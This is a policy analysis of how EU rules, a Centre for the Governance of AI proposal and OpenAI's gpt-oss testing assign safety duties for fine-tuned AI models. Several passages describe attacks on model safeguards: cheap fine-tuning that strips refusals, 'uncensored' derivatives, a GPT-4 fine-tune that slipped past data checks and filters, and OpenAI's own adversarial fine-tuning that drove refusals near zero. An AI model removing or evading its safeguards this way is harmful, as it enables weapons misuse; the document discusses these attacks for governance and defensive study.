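The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before providers' duties began to apply. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

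The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission usually takes training above 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower figure and another 126 possibly above it.

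The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It approved the content of a draft in July 2025, and the guidelines are now available online in all 24 official EU languages.

The Commission had consulted on its approach that spring, including on the position of modifiers (European Commission, 2025). The one-third threshold was already in the April version, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The final text clarified that this threshold applies only to modifications by other companies. If the original provider keeps training its own model, the result is still the same model, however much compute the provider adds. The Commission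 also raised the compute threshold for classing a model as general-purpose, after deciding that some of its smallest examples were academic or non-profit research models that poorly represented what the Act should cover.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a paid interface, it may be unclear who has modified it. The Commission would decide case by case and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. On that view, a model that a customer fine-tuned on OpenAI's computers might still be OpenAI's, because OpenAI keeps control of it, and OpenAI's duties would continue to cover it.

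A company can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. This happens if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company puts a product containing the model on sale there anyway.

### How far ordinary fine-tuning falls below the line

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

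A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took about 6.3×10^24 operations, and a third of that is 2.1×10^24. The table compares this one-third threshold with a full fine-tune of the same model on 100 million tokens, a fairly large dataset for fine-tuning. The costs assume $100 million for 10^26 operations, the two figures that California's SB 1047 used as thresholds for an original model.

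| Training | Tokens | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 | $6.3 million |
| One third of the original | 5 trillion | 2.1×10^24 | $2.1 million |
| Fine-tune on 100 million tokens | 100 million | 4.2×10^19 | $42 |

The fine-tune would have to be 50,000 times larger to reach the line. Choosing a smaller model would not help the modifier reach it on less data, because the number of parameters cancels out. If the modifier trains all the parameters on *d* tokens, it crosses the line when

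6 × *N* × *d* > ⅓ × 6 × *N* × *D*, or *d* > *D*/3.

To cross the threshold for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier must therefore train it on more than 5 trillion. Hardly anyone who adapts a model for a hospital or law firm has that much text. Companies that continue a model's original broad training, perhaps to teach it another language, are more likely to come close.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would catch modifiers of large models sooner than modifiers of small ones. But a relative threshold rises with the size of the original model. For a model trained with 5×10^26 operations, the EU threshold is about 1.7×10^26, more than five times SB 1047's fixed threshold for fine-tuning. A company that trained a new model from scratch with a tenth as much computation, about 1.7×10^25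 operations, would already be above the Act's systemic-risk threshold.

The rule of thumb also has no method for adding up changes by different people. If three companies modify a model one after another, each using a fifth of the original compute, the final model has had 60% more training compute than the original, but no company has reached the one-third threshold.

A related gap affects models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a model with 9×10^24 operations and another adds 2×10^24, the total of 1.1×10^25 is high enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, but the modifier has used less than a third of the original compute. Neither company is then clearly the provider of the finished model. The Commission could reply that crossing the threshold is itself a significant change, though the guidelines don't discuss this case.

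### When nobody will say how much compute the original took

If the original provider has not disclosed how much computation the original model took and the modifier cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of the original compute. That is about 3.3×10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models (a third of 10^23).

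These substitutes can be much stricter than the main rule. If the 70-billion-parameter model's developer had kept its training data secret, and nobody could estimate the amount, the threshold would fall from 2.1×10^24 to 3.3×10^22 operations. The modifier would reach it after about 79 billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $33,000, instead of after 5 trillion tokens. Some serious projects by medium-sized companies would exceed it.

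A modifier can usually avoid this if the original developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens. The Commission accepts any reasonable method of estimating compute, with a margin of error up to 30%. But a developer that withholds the figures makes its modifiers more likely to become providers, and does none of the resulting work itself.

The Act contributes to this problem because it may give modifiers no right to see the compute figure they need. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities covers the computing resources used in training, but the Commission's list of what a provider must give to companies building on the model does not include them.

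### What a modifier owes above the line

The consequences of crossing the line depend on the original model. An ordinary general-purpose model is one without systemic risk.

| Original model | Modification below the line | Modification above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary general-purpose model | The modifier has none of a model provider's duties | The modifier documents its changes, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the new data |
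| Systemic-risk model | The modifier has none of a model provider's duties | The modifier has the duties above and must also assess and reduce the modified model's systemic risks |

When a modifier of an ordinary model passes the one-third threshold, its new duties are mostly paperwork. It must describe its changes for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the new training content. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The documentation must include the results of any evaluation, but a provider of an ordinary model has no duty to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

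A modifier that uses more than one third of the original compute to change a systemic-risk model takes on much heavier duties. The Commission presumes that the modified model is also among the most capable, so the modifier must evaluate it, including by trying to break its safeguards, and reduce any risks found. The modifier must also report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and notify the Commission within two weeks.

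Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification and makes no exception for systemic-risk models. The guidelines repeat that limit for documentation and copyright but not for systemic risk. That omission is sensible because, as Qi and colleagues' experiments showed, nobody can test a modification separately from the model it has changed.

A modifier can use benchmark results or other evidence of capabilities to argue that its version is not among the most advanced models. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot rely on good safeguards, because the Commission's view is that somebody still has to manage the risk of a dangerous model that has them. A modifier whose version can do only a narrow range of tasks may have a better argument, since such a model might no longer be general-purpose.

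A modifier below the one-third threshold can still have duties under other parts of the Act. Someone who builds a modified model into a product may be the provider of an AI system, and would have separate obligations if the Act classes the system's use as high-risk. Those obligations begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### What the original provider should have foreseen

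The European Commission gives several reasons for the one-third threshold. It expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to matter to the authorities and to companies that build on it. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of new data, which is relevant to the copyright and summary duties. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification will change the risk.

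If a modifier has no duties below the one-third threshold, only the original provider could be responsible for the model's systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and safety that can spread through the value chain. The most sensible reading is that the provider of a systemic-risk model should consider smaller modifications that it can reasonably foresee, such as fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals. This doesn't mean the provider can foresee every smaller change, and the guidelines don't claim that it can.

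Recital 110 supports this reading. It lists a model's release strategy and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. A developer that tested its refusals thoroughly but never considered that someone might remove them would have omitted one of these factors.

The original provider probably does not have to find and test every modified version of its model. The Act requires it to manage risk throughout the model's lifecycle, but the Commission counts further development as part of that lifecycle only when it is done by the provider or on its behalf. So the provider of an open-weight model would try likely modifications on its own copy and plan its safeguards and release accordingly.

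The amount of computation is also a poor guide to what a developer can foresee. Anyone who releases a model's weights can predict that someone will remove its refusals, which may cost very little. Another cheap fine-tune might make the model misbehave in ways that surprise even experts. A company that spends millions of dollars training a model on more ordinary web text may get a result that the original developer could have predicted quite well. If foreseeability were the test, the kind of change would matter at least as much as its size.

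The original provider of a model not classified as posing systemic risk has no duty to assess that risk. A modifier that uses less than one third of the original compute has no such duty either, so neither company has to consider whether the modification has made the model dangerous. The Commission can designate a smaller model as systemic-risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. But it has to learn of the model first, and modifiers below the threshold do not have to notify it.

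### The code of practice and information for modifiers

The Act states a provider's duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice gives more detail. In the code's safety and security chapter, which is for providers of systemic-risk models, companies agree to make their safeguards robust against adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. They also agree to test their models with methods that match what people trying to misuse them could achieve. The testing commitment resembles the American institute's advice.

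Companies that sign the chapter write a framework for managing systemic risk and a report on each model. They send both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company that doesn't sign may comply in another way, but it must explain its measures. The Commission warns that it may ask such companies for more information, including about modifications to their models.

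The code therefore gives European regulators something more specific to check than SB 53 gives California regulators. But the commitments cover only the most advanced models, and signing is voluntary.

The Act does less to help honest modifiers test their own versions. A provider must give companies that build AI systems on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's list of this information includes the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the technical requirements and some information about the training data. It does not include the results of dangerous capability evaluations, which a modifier would need to compare its version with the original. Providers must keep the full record of their testing for the AI Office, but they don't have to share it with companies that build on the model.

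The right to information also belongs to companies that integrate a model into an AI system. Someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes only the new weights may not be building a system, and on a strict reading would then have no right to the documentation. A company that builds a system can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the model's provider has broken the law.

### Cheap changes and the limits of an indicative rule

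The obvious objection to the one-third threshold is that dangerous changes can take little computation. A modifier could use any of the fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed and stay well below a third of the original computation. Merging two models takes almost no computation, and removing a model's refusals takes very little.

Governor Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047, but that bill would still have made the original developer responsible for foreseeable dangers in smaller fine-tunes. The European rule imposes this responsibility only by implication, and only if the original is a systemic-risk model.

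The Commission concedes in its guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, because it expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute. It may change its approach as technology develops, and it is looking for other measures of capability that smaller companies could apply easily.

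There is a reasonable case for starting with compute. A modifier can estimate it before spending any money, and two people using the same figures will get roughly the same answer. A test based on danger would require the modifier to evaluate its model before it knew whether the law required an evaluation. Fraser and colleagues reported unstable safety scores, which suggests that such a test might also give different answers to modifiers who had made the same changes.

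The Commission also defends the criterion as only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A $42 fine-tune could meet that test by removing the refusals from a powerful model. On this reading, the Commission could treat whoever made the fine-tune as the provider, even though it used very little compute.

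The European Commission's own public explanation makes that harder. In its answers to common questions, the Commission tells modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", by which it means using more than a third of the original compute. A small firm that read this page and calculated its compute use would be surprised to learn that it had become the provider of a systemic-risk model.

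A modifier that had spent $42 would also be unable to do what the law required if it counted as a provider, because it would owe the same evaluations and incident reports as a company that had spent $100 million. The Commission has good reason to avoid that result, but the Act has no lighter set of duties for someone who makes a small but dangerous change. A modifier is either a provider or not, and the rule of thumb leaves nearly all modifiers with no duties as providers.

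### Exemptions for open models

Providers that release ordinary models under a free and open-source licence have fewer duties. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation for the authorities or the separate documentation for companies building on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

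To qualify, a provider must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It must publish the weights and enough information for others to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. A licence that allows only research, or that requires large companies to pay, does not qualify. A model also does not qualify if people can use it only through the provider's own website and the site charges for access or carries advertising.

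The Commission allows a licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular users. This leaves room for the responsible-use licences that the Partnership on AI recommends. But a developer that forbids a long list of merely undesirable uses risks losing the exemption.

The exemption can also cover a modifier that has crossed the one-third threshold. If the modifier publishes its version of an ordinary model under a qualifying licence, it is exempt from most of the documentation duty, and its main remaining duties concern copyright and the summary of its new data. People who build on that version may therefore learn less about how it differs from the original than the one-third rule was meant to ensure.

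None of these exemptions applies to systemic-risk models. Neither the original developer nor a modifier that becomes the provider of such a model can avoid assessing its dangers by giving the weights away. If a developer uploads its model to a public repository such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, not the site.

### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain changes to the supervision of general-purpose models and to codes of practice, but no change to the point at which a modifier becomes a provider. The Commission loses the power to give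 a code general legal force, so the code's commitments on fine-tuning attacks remain voluntary.

The Omnibus also bans companies from marketing AI systems that are intended to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban treats modification differently, because recital 12 requires those safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification".

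A company that sells an image generator therefore has to prepare for clever prompts, but probably not for a user who retrains the underlying model. If someone does retrain it and markets the result as a tool for making such images, that person is offering a banned system, however little compute the retraining used. Because the ban depends on the system's purpose and the quality of its safeguards, it can cover changes that use too little compute to trigger the one-third rule. The Omnibus recital doesn't define a significant technical modification. The threshold can hardly be a third of the original compute, since the company would then have to guard against almost every fine-tune.

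The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a small company that has become a provider is therefore €15 million, even if its turnover is far lower.

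Providers that placed models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some modifiers may be working with original models whose documentation is not yet due. The Commission has promised a collaborative and proportionate approach. It has had its full powers for only two months, too short a time to tell whether it will treat one third as a firm boundary or act against a smaller modification that has made a powerful model more dangerous.

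## A tiered proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI

The European rule assigns responsibility for a derivative model mainly on the basis of computation. In March 2025, four months before the Commission published that rule, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, proposed considering instead what the modifier knew and how dangerous the result might be. The *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published their paper that August. They wrote mainly for the EU and Britain. They assumed that governments would regulate the original developers of powerful models in any case, and asked whether modifiers needed rules as well.

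### Three options

Governments could put duties directly on modifiers. The main advantage is that a regulator could then act against someone whose changes had made a model dangerous, without waiting for the original developer. The main drawback is the number of people the regulator would have to supervise. Small firms would feel the cost most, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules, hoping not to be caught. Williams and colleagues also worry that if many more firms had to produce safety cases, there might not be enough specialists to write them well, and regulators might not have time to read them properly.

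Alternatively, governments could require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, and several large developers say they already take some of the steps involved. But it may leave the regulator without power to act against a modifier who has done something dangerous. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent company is not allowed to use, unless the law made whoever had economic control responsible. Developers might also protect themselves by forbidding modification altogether, or by storing customers' chats for long periods.

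Critics had already attacked duties of this kind during the fight over SB 1047. In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Howell (2024) compared them to a law that made artists liable for any offence caused by other people's adaptations of their work. Artists would release very little under such a law, and Howell expected AI developers to stop releasing open models for the same reason. The comparison is a good argument against making the original developer responsible for everything, but Williams and colleagues recommend only that the developer identify which modifications are likely to make the risk unacceptable and add safeguards where feasible and appropriate. They do not recommend SB 1047's ban on releasing a model whose risks are unreasonable.

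The lightest option is to add no regulation, and either clarify how existing liability law applies or publish voluntary guidance. This approach burdens hardly anyone, and guidance needs no new legislation. But it may not give developers enough reason to change their practices, and many modifiers are too small to spend much time on guidance they are free to ignore.

Williams and colleagues think that the three options may work best in combination.

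### What can go wrong if only modifiers have duties

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a reason not to rely on the first option alone. It uses game theory to study how an original developer and a modifier respond to each other when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both.

In the simplest version, the original developer brings the model to safety level *b*₀, and the modifier then raises it to *b*₁. Safer products earn more, so the revenue is *r* × *b*₁, of which the original developer gets a share *δ*. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Their profits are

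original developer: *δrb*₁ − *c*₀*b*₀²

modifier: (1 − *δ*)*rb*₁ − *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Suppose they split the revenue equally, *r* is 4, and both cost constants are 1. With no regulation, each company does best by adding one unit of safety, so the product reaches level 2 and each company earns 3.

Suppose the regulator requires the modifier to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6. The original developer can do no safety work, because the modifier must reach 1.6 anyway. The original developer then earns 3.2, which is more than before, while the modifier does all the safety work and earns 0.64. Safety falls from 2 to 1.6 even though both companies comply with the law. If the regulator instead requires at least 1 from the original developer and 2.2 from the modifier, the product reaches 2.2, and the two companies together earn slightly more than they did without regulation.

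(The full model also lets the companies bargain over the split and choose how well the product performs, and the same effect appears across a wide range of cases.)

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains that a "weak" rule is one set at or below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway. He also says that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. In the simplest version, the modifier can only add safety, so the model leaves out fine-tuning that strips a model's refusals, which is an important omission for derivatives. The model also assumes that the companies share revenue, but a hobbyist who downloads free weights shares none. The result is therefore a warning about commercial supply chains, where it supports putting duties on original developers first or on both companies at once.

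### Safety buffers and other tools for original developers

Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty a government could place on an original developer. The most distinctive is a safety buffer, a margin the developer leaves for modifications others are likely to make.

For example, a developer might decide that its model would be too dangerous if it correctly answered 60% of a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses. If fine-tuning and added tools could plausibly raise the score by 15 points, the developer would treat 45% as its limit. It would also tell modifiers how much they could change the model before they would probably use up the 15-point margin, perhaps by naming a maximum amount of fine-tuning or a type of data to avoid. A modifier that stays within these limits has some assurance that the original safety work still applies, so it might need to do much less testing.

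The American safety institute and Davidson and colleagues had recommended a similar margin. Nobody has a good way to set its size, since the gains that Davidson and colleagues reviewed varied so much between techniques. As with the EU's threshold, several modifiers could each stay within the limits and together exceed them. A margin makes more sense for capabilities, which usually grow gradually, than for refusals, because someone can remove nearly all of those at once. For refusals, the developer has to ask what the model could do without any.

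Williams and colleagues say that many of their tools would be impractical for open models, but they do not assess each tool. The last column below is based on what a developer can still do once people have copies of the model.

| Tool | What the original developer does | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tries out modifications that could increase risk and adds safeguards | Works before release, but later findings cannot change existing copies |
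| Buffer | Leaves a margin for likely modifications | Works, but has to be larger, and the developer cannot correct a mistake |
| Stated safe limits | Says which modifications are prohibited or likely to use up the buffer | Helps honest modifiers, but is hard to enforce |
| Sharing information | Explains the model's capabilities and limitations | Works |
| Vetting customers | Checks who they are before letting them modify the model | Fails as soon as one approved person shares a copy |
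| Monitoring | Watches how customers fine-tune the model and cuts off those who break the rules | Fails, except for derivatives that people publish |
| Restricting modification | Blocks fine-tuning above a certain amount of computation, or checks it first | Fails |

Even a developer that keeps its weights private can miss harmful modifications. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. Their method got past both an inspection of the training data and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Vetting customers is also difficult, because a developer that wanted to refuse those who had broken the rules elsewhere would need a central register of offenders, which does not exist.

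Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, reach much the same conclusion about open weights. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They would judge an open model by how capable a well-resourced modifier could make it, and treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a model available only through an interface. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models grow, so a buffer that was big enough for one model may be too small for a larger one.

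When the risk is intolerable, Tse and colleagues would suspend the release. For intermediate risks, they suggest opening access in stages, citing GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered broader access through an interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, so it shows that a staged release is practical but not that it made the model safe. Staging also does not address modifications made after the weights are published.

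### When a modifier would have duties

Since original developers cannot prevent every dangerous modification, Williams and colleagues expect that some modifiers will eventually need duties of their own. Choosing which ones is difficult because all fifteen criteria considered in the appendix to their preprint have drawbacks. A company's size is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of risk. An improvement in capability is a better indicator, but nobody can measure it until after the modification. A ban on fine-tuning with weapons-related data requires someone to separate that data from ordinary biology data.

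They therefore combine several criteria. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already under regulation and at least one of the following was true:

- The modifier had significantly altered the model's safeguards, either on purpose or knowingly.
- The modifier had some other reason to believe that the modification could have made the risk unacceptable.

The proposal suggests three warning signs for the second condition: the original developer has said explicitly that such a modification could be too risky, the modified model is much more capable than the original at tasks in high-risk fields, or the modification used a great deal of computation.

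For that last sign, they suggest setting the initial level very high, for example at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation. If that threshold were the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, a modifier would reach the warning level at 10^24 operations. That much computation costs about $1 million at the prices used earlier. The earlier $42 fine-tune used roughly 24,000 times less.

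This figure is still stricter than the EU's one-third threshold, which would be about 170 times higher for an original model trained with 5×10^26 operations. It is also only one of three signs, so a modification that uses little compute could still count.

A modifier that met the test would have two duties. It would register with the authority, describing the original model, the changes and its planned use of the modified model. It would also have to show either that the changes had not made the risk unacceptable, for instance because the original safety case still held, or that it had dealt with the risk. It might do this by adding safeguards or by using the model only in a restricted environment, though a modifier that publishes the weights cannot restrict the model's use in this way.

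The test works best on people who remove safeguards openly. Someone who uploads a derivative labelled "uncensored" has clearly altered the safeguards on purpose, and if the original model is regulated, the authority could act even if the modification cost very little. Williams and colleagues would allow an exemption if the original developer had shown that its model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. This would exempt most harmless uncensored models. It would also reward original developers for testing their models without safeguards, since those who modify the models would then have fewer duties.

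Williams and colleagues' test applies only if the original model is regulated. They accept that someone might improve a less advanced model enough to make it too dangerous, but their test would not cover that person. They limited it this way to support existing regulation without extending it to more models. This is a reasonable way to keep the scheme small, but the EU's rule misses the same cases.

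### Does the test reward not looking?

Two firms might fine-tune the same regulated model on harmless data. The first runs a safety test, finds that the model now refuses far fewer dangerous requests, and releases it anyway. The second releases its model without testing. The first firm has knowingly released a model with weaker safeguards, while the second can say it didn't know, so a lawyer might well advise the first firm not to test next time.

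The phrase "reason to believe" helps a little, because a regulator could ask what a sensible firm would have concluded, regardless of what this one thought. But researchers have known since 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a strict regulator could say that nearly everyone who fine-tunes a powerful model has reason to worry. The duties would then cover the small firms that the proposal was meant to spare. Williams and colleagues do not define "unacceptable", and they acknowledge that their approach leaves modifiers to make this judgement themselves.

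A firm that modifies a model could use the original developer's stated limits to judge whether it has duties. It could assume that it had none if it stayed within the limits, and could hardly claim ignorance if it went beyond them. But this gives the original developer a lot of influence over who has duties. A cautious company could warn against almost every modification, which would protect it from blame and shift the work to its customers. A regulator would have to check that the warnings were honest, and Williams and colleagues suggest that authorities could give guidance on which modifications are risky.

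Later proposals avoid the problem by not making duties depend on knowledge. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that modifiers re-check safety after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor, with at least a spot check of key scenarios. It also recommends that they say which parts of the original documentation still hold. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each company the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act, or could reasonably develop that ability. A firm that could easily have run a test would be responsible for running it. Both are recommendations rather than law, and the second is vague enough that two companies could each argue the other was better placed to do a task. Still, either would be a useful addition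 to the scheme.

Williams and colleagues claim that their combination of criteria would be relatively hard to game. That seems right compared with a compute threshold alone, which a modifier can avoid by stopping training just below the line. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar trick under the EU's separate rules for high-risk systems. A company might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect was the same. A test based on danger is harder to avoid by changing technique, but easier to avoid by not checking whether the modified model is dangerous.

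### The comparison with aircraft

In their appendix, Williams and colleagues look at how other industries handle modification, and aviation is the closest match. In the United States and the EU, no aircraft can enter commercial use without a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety rules. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, say by fitting winglets to save fuel, must obtain a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it has to test and document how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just show that the winglets are well made. Minor changes face lighter requirements, and a very extensive redesign may need a new type certificate.

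Two parts of the aviation rules carry over well to AI. The modifier has to show that the finished product is safe, which is sensible for fine-tuned models because fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can still make it unsafe. The amount of scrutiny also depends on the change, so a trivial repair doesn't require recertifying the aircraft.

The rest of the aviation approach applies poorly to AI. A supplemental certificate builds on an existing approval, but the EU and the American states that regulate powerful models do not certify them before release. Aviation regulators can also sort changes by their effect on properties such as weight, balance and structural strength, which engineers know how to calculate. Language models have no comparable list of properties, and the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect on safety.

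Enforcement is an even bigger difference. An authority can ground an aircraft and knows roughly who owns one, but it can't stop people from using downloaded weights and doesn't know who has them. Aviation rules are also written on the assumption that the company fitting the winglets wants the aircraft to fly safely. Some people who modify AI models want the dangerous result, and they will not apply for a certificate. The comparison is most useful for a company that sells a modified model under its own name.

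### Guidance first, and modifiers last

Williams and colleagues would have governments phase in these duties, starting with voluntary guidance for both sides. Modifiers would choose models that came with proper documentation, avoid changes likely to increase risk, and assess any change they were worried about before putting the model into use. Original developers would say which changes were risky and recommend ways to test the modified model.

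Governments that regulate original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should impose duties on modifiers last, and only if modified models continue to cause enough harm to justify them despite the earlier steps. In the meantime, governments should watch for harm involving AI models and investigate whether anyone had modified the model.

This order is easy to defend on present evidence. Williams and colleagues found that verified examples of modifiers causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce". Modified versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, have made it easier to produce realistic deepfakes, and people have plausibly used them to make pornographic images of real people without consent. But the press reports that Williams and colleagues cite do not establish whether anyone had modified the models involved. It would be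 hard to justify registering large numbers of developers on this evidence.

But the scarcity may reflect poor record-keeping more than a lack of harm. Williams and colleagues themselves note that it is difficult to prove that a modification caused an injury, and that journalists usually report misuse without asking which model was used. They also say that light duties such as registration would help regulators learn who modifies models and what risks they create. Yet their scheme introduces registration only in the last step, after regulators have the evidence that registration would help them collect. A voluntary register, or a duty to record which model a derivative came from, could start much earlier at little cost.

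Waiting is also riskier for some harms than for others. A government can learn from a run of deepfake cases and tighten the rules, but it would not want to wait until a modified model had helped someone release a virus. For dangers of that kind, a test showing that modified versions had become dangerous would be a better trigger for tighter rules than the number of people harmed. The authorities could add this trigger without changing the rest of the scheme.

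## OpenAI's test of how dangerous its open model could be made

Williams and colleagues want original developers to work out, before release, what others could do to their models. OpenAI tried this in the summer of 2025. Before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss, it trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them and measured the result.

gpt-oss comes in two sizes. OpenAI tested the larger, which has about 117 billion parameters and can run on a single high-end chip. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models on 5 August 2025, determined attackers could fine-tune them for harm, and the company would then be unable to add safeguards or withdraw access.

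### The question and the imagined attacker

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that an attacker can modify the released version. They asked how capable gpt-oss could become in dangerous fields, and whether it would then exceed what people could already get from other models.

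OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues tested the first two fields but left out the third because they thought gpt-oss was far from High capability in it and extra training was unlikely to change this.

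OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good computing infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using the company's own training software. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests and others to be better at biology or hacking, and gave them tools such as a web browser.

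That budget is far larger than most modifiers have. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $4.2 million, and a third of it is $1.4 million. The imagined attacker could therefore afford roughly as much training as the EU rule allows before a modifier becomes a provider. (The European Commission thinks that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how anything larger would change the risk.)

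### What the altered models could do

Removing the refusals was easy. The researchers brought the refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero while keeping the model's general abilities.

In biology, the altered model did well on written questions but worse at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The table compares its results with the human baselines OpenAI reports.

| Test | Human baseline | Altered gpt-oss |
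|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert); 54% (expert consensus) | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

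Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers and had judged to be below High. On the four biology tests they ran themselves, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model with web access.

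Training the model for hacking had much less effect. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from problems that had little to do with security, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches. Someone who modified the model only to make it a more reliable assistant might therefore also improve its hacking, without training it on any hacking material.

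### The outside review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and had a one-hour meeting with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI says that they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and replaced an outdated virology test.

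METR (2025) published its own account that October. It had made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may come from METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High. METR counts this request as only partly met because OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but would not show them or explain the reasoning behind them.

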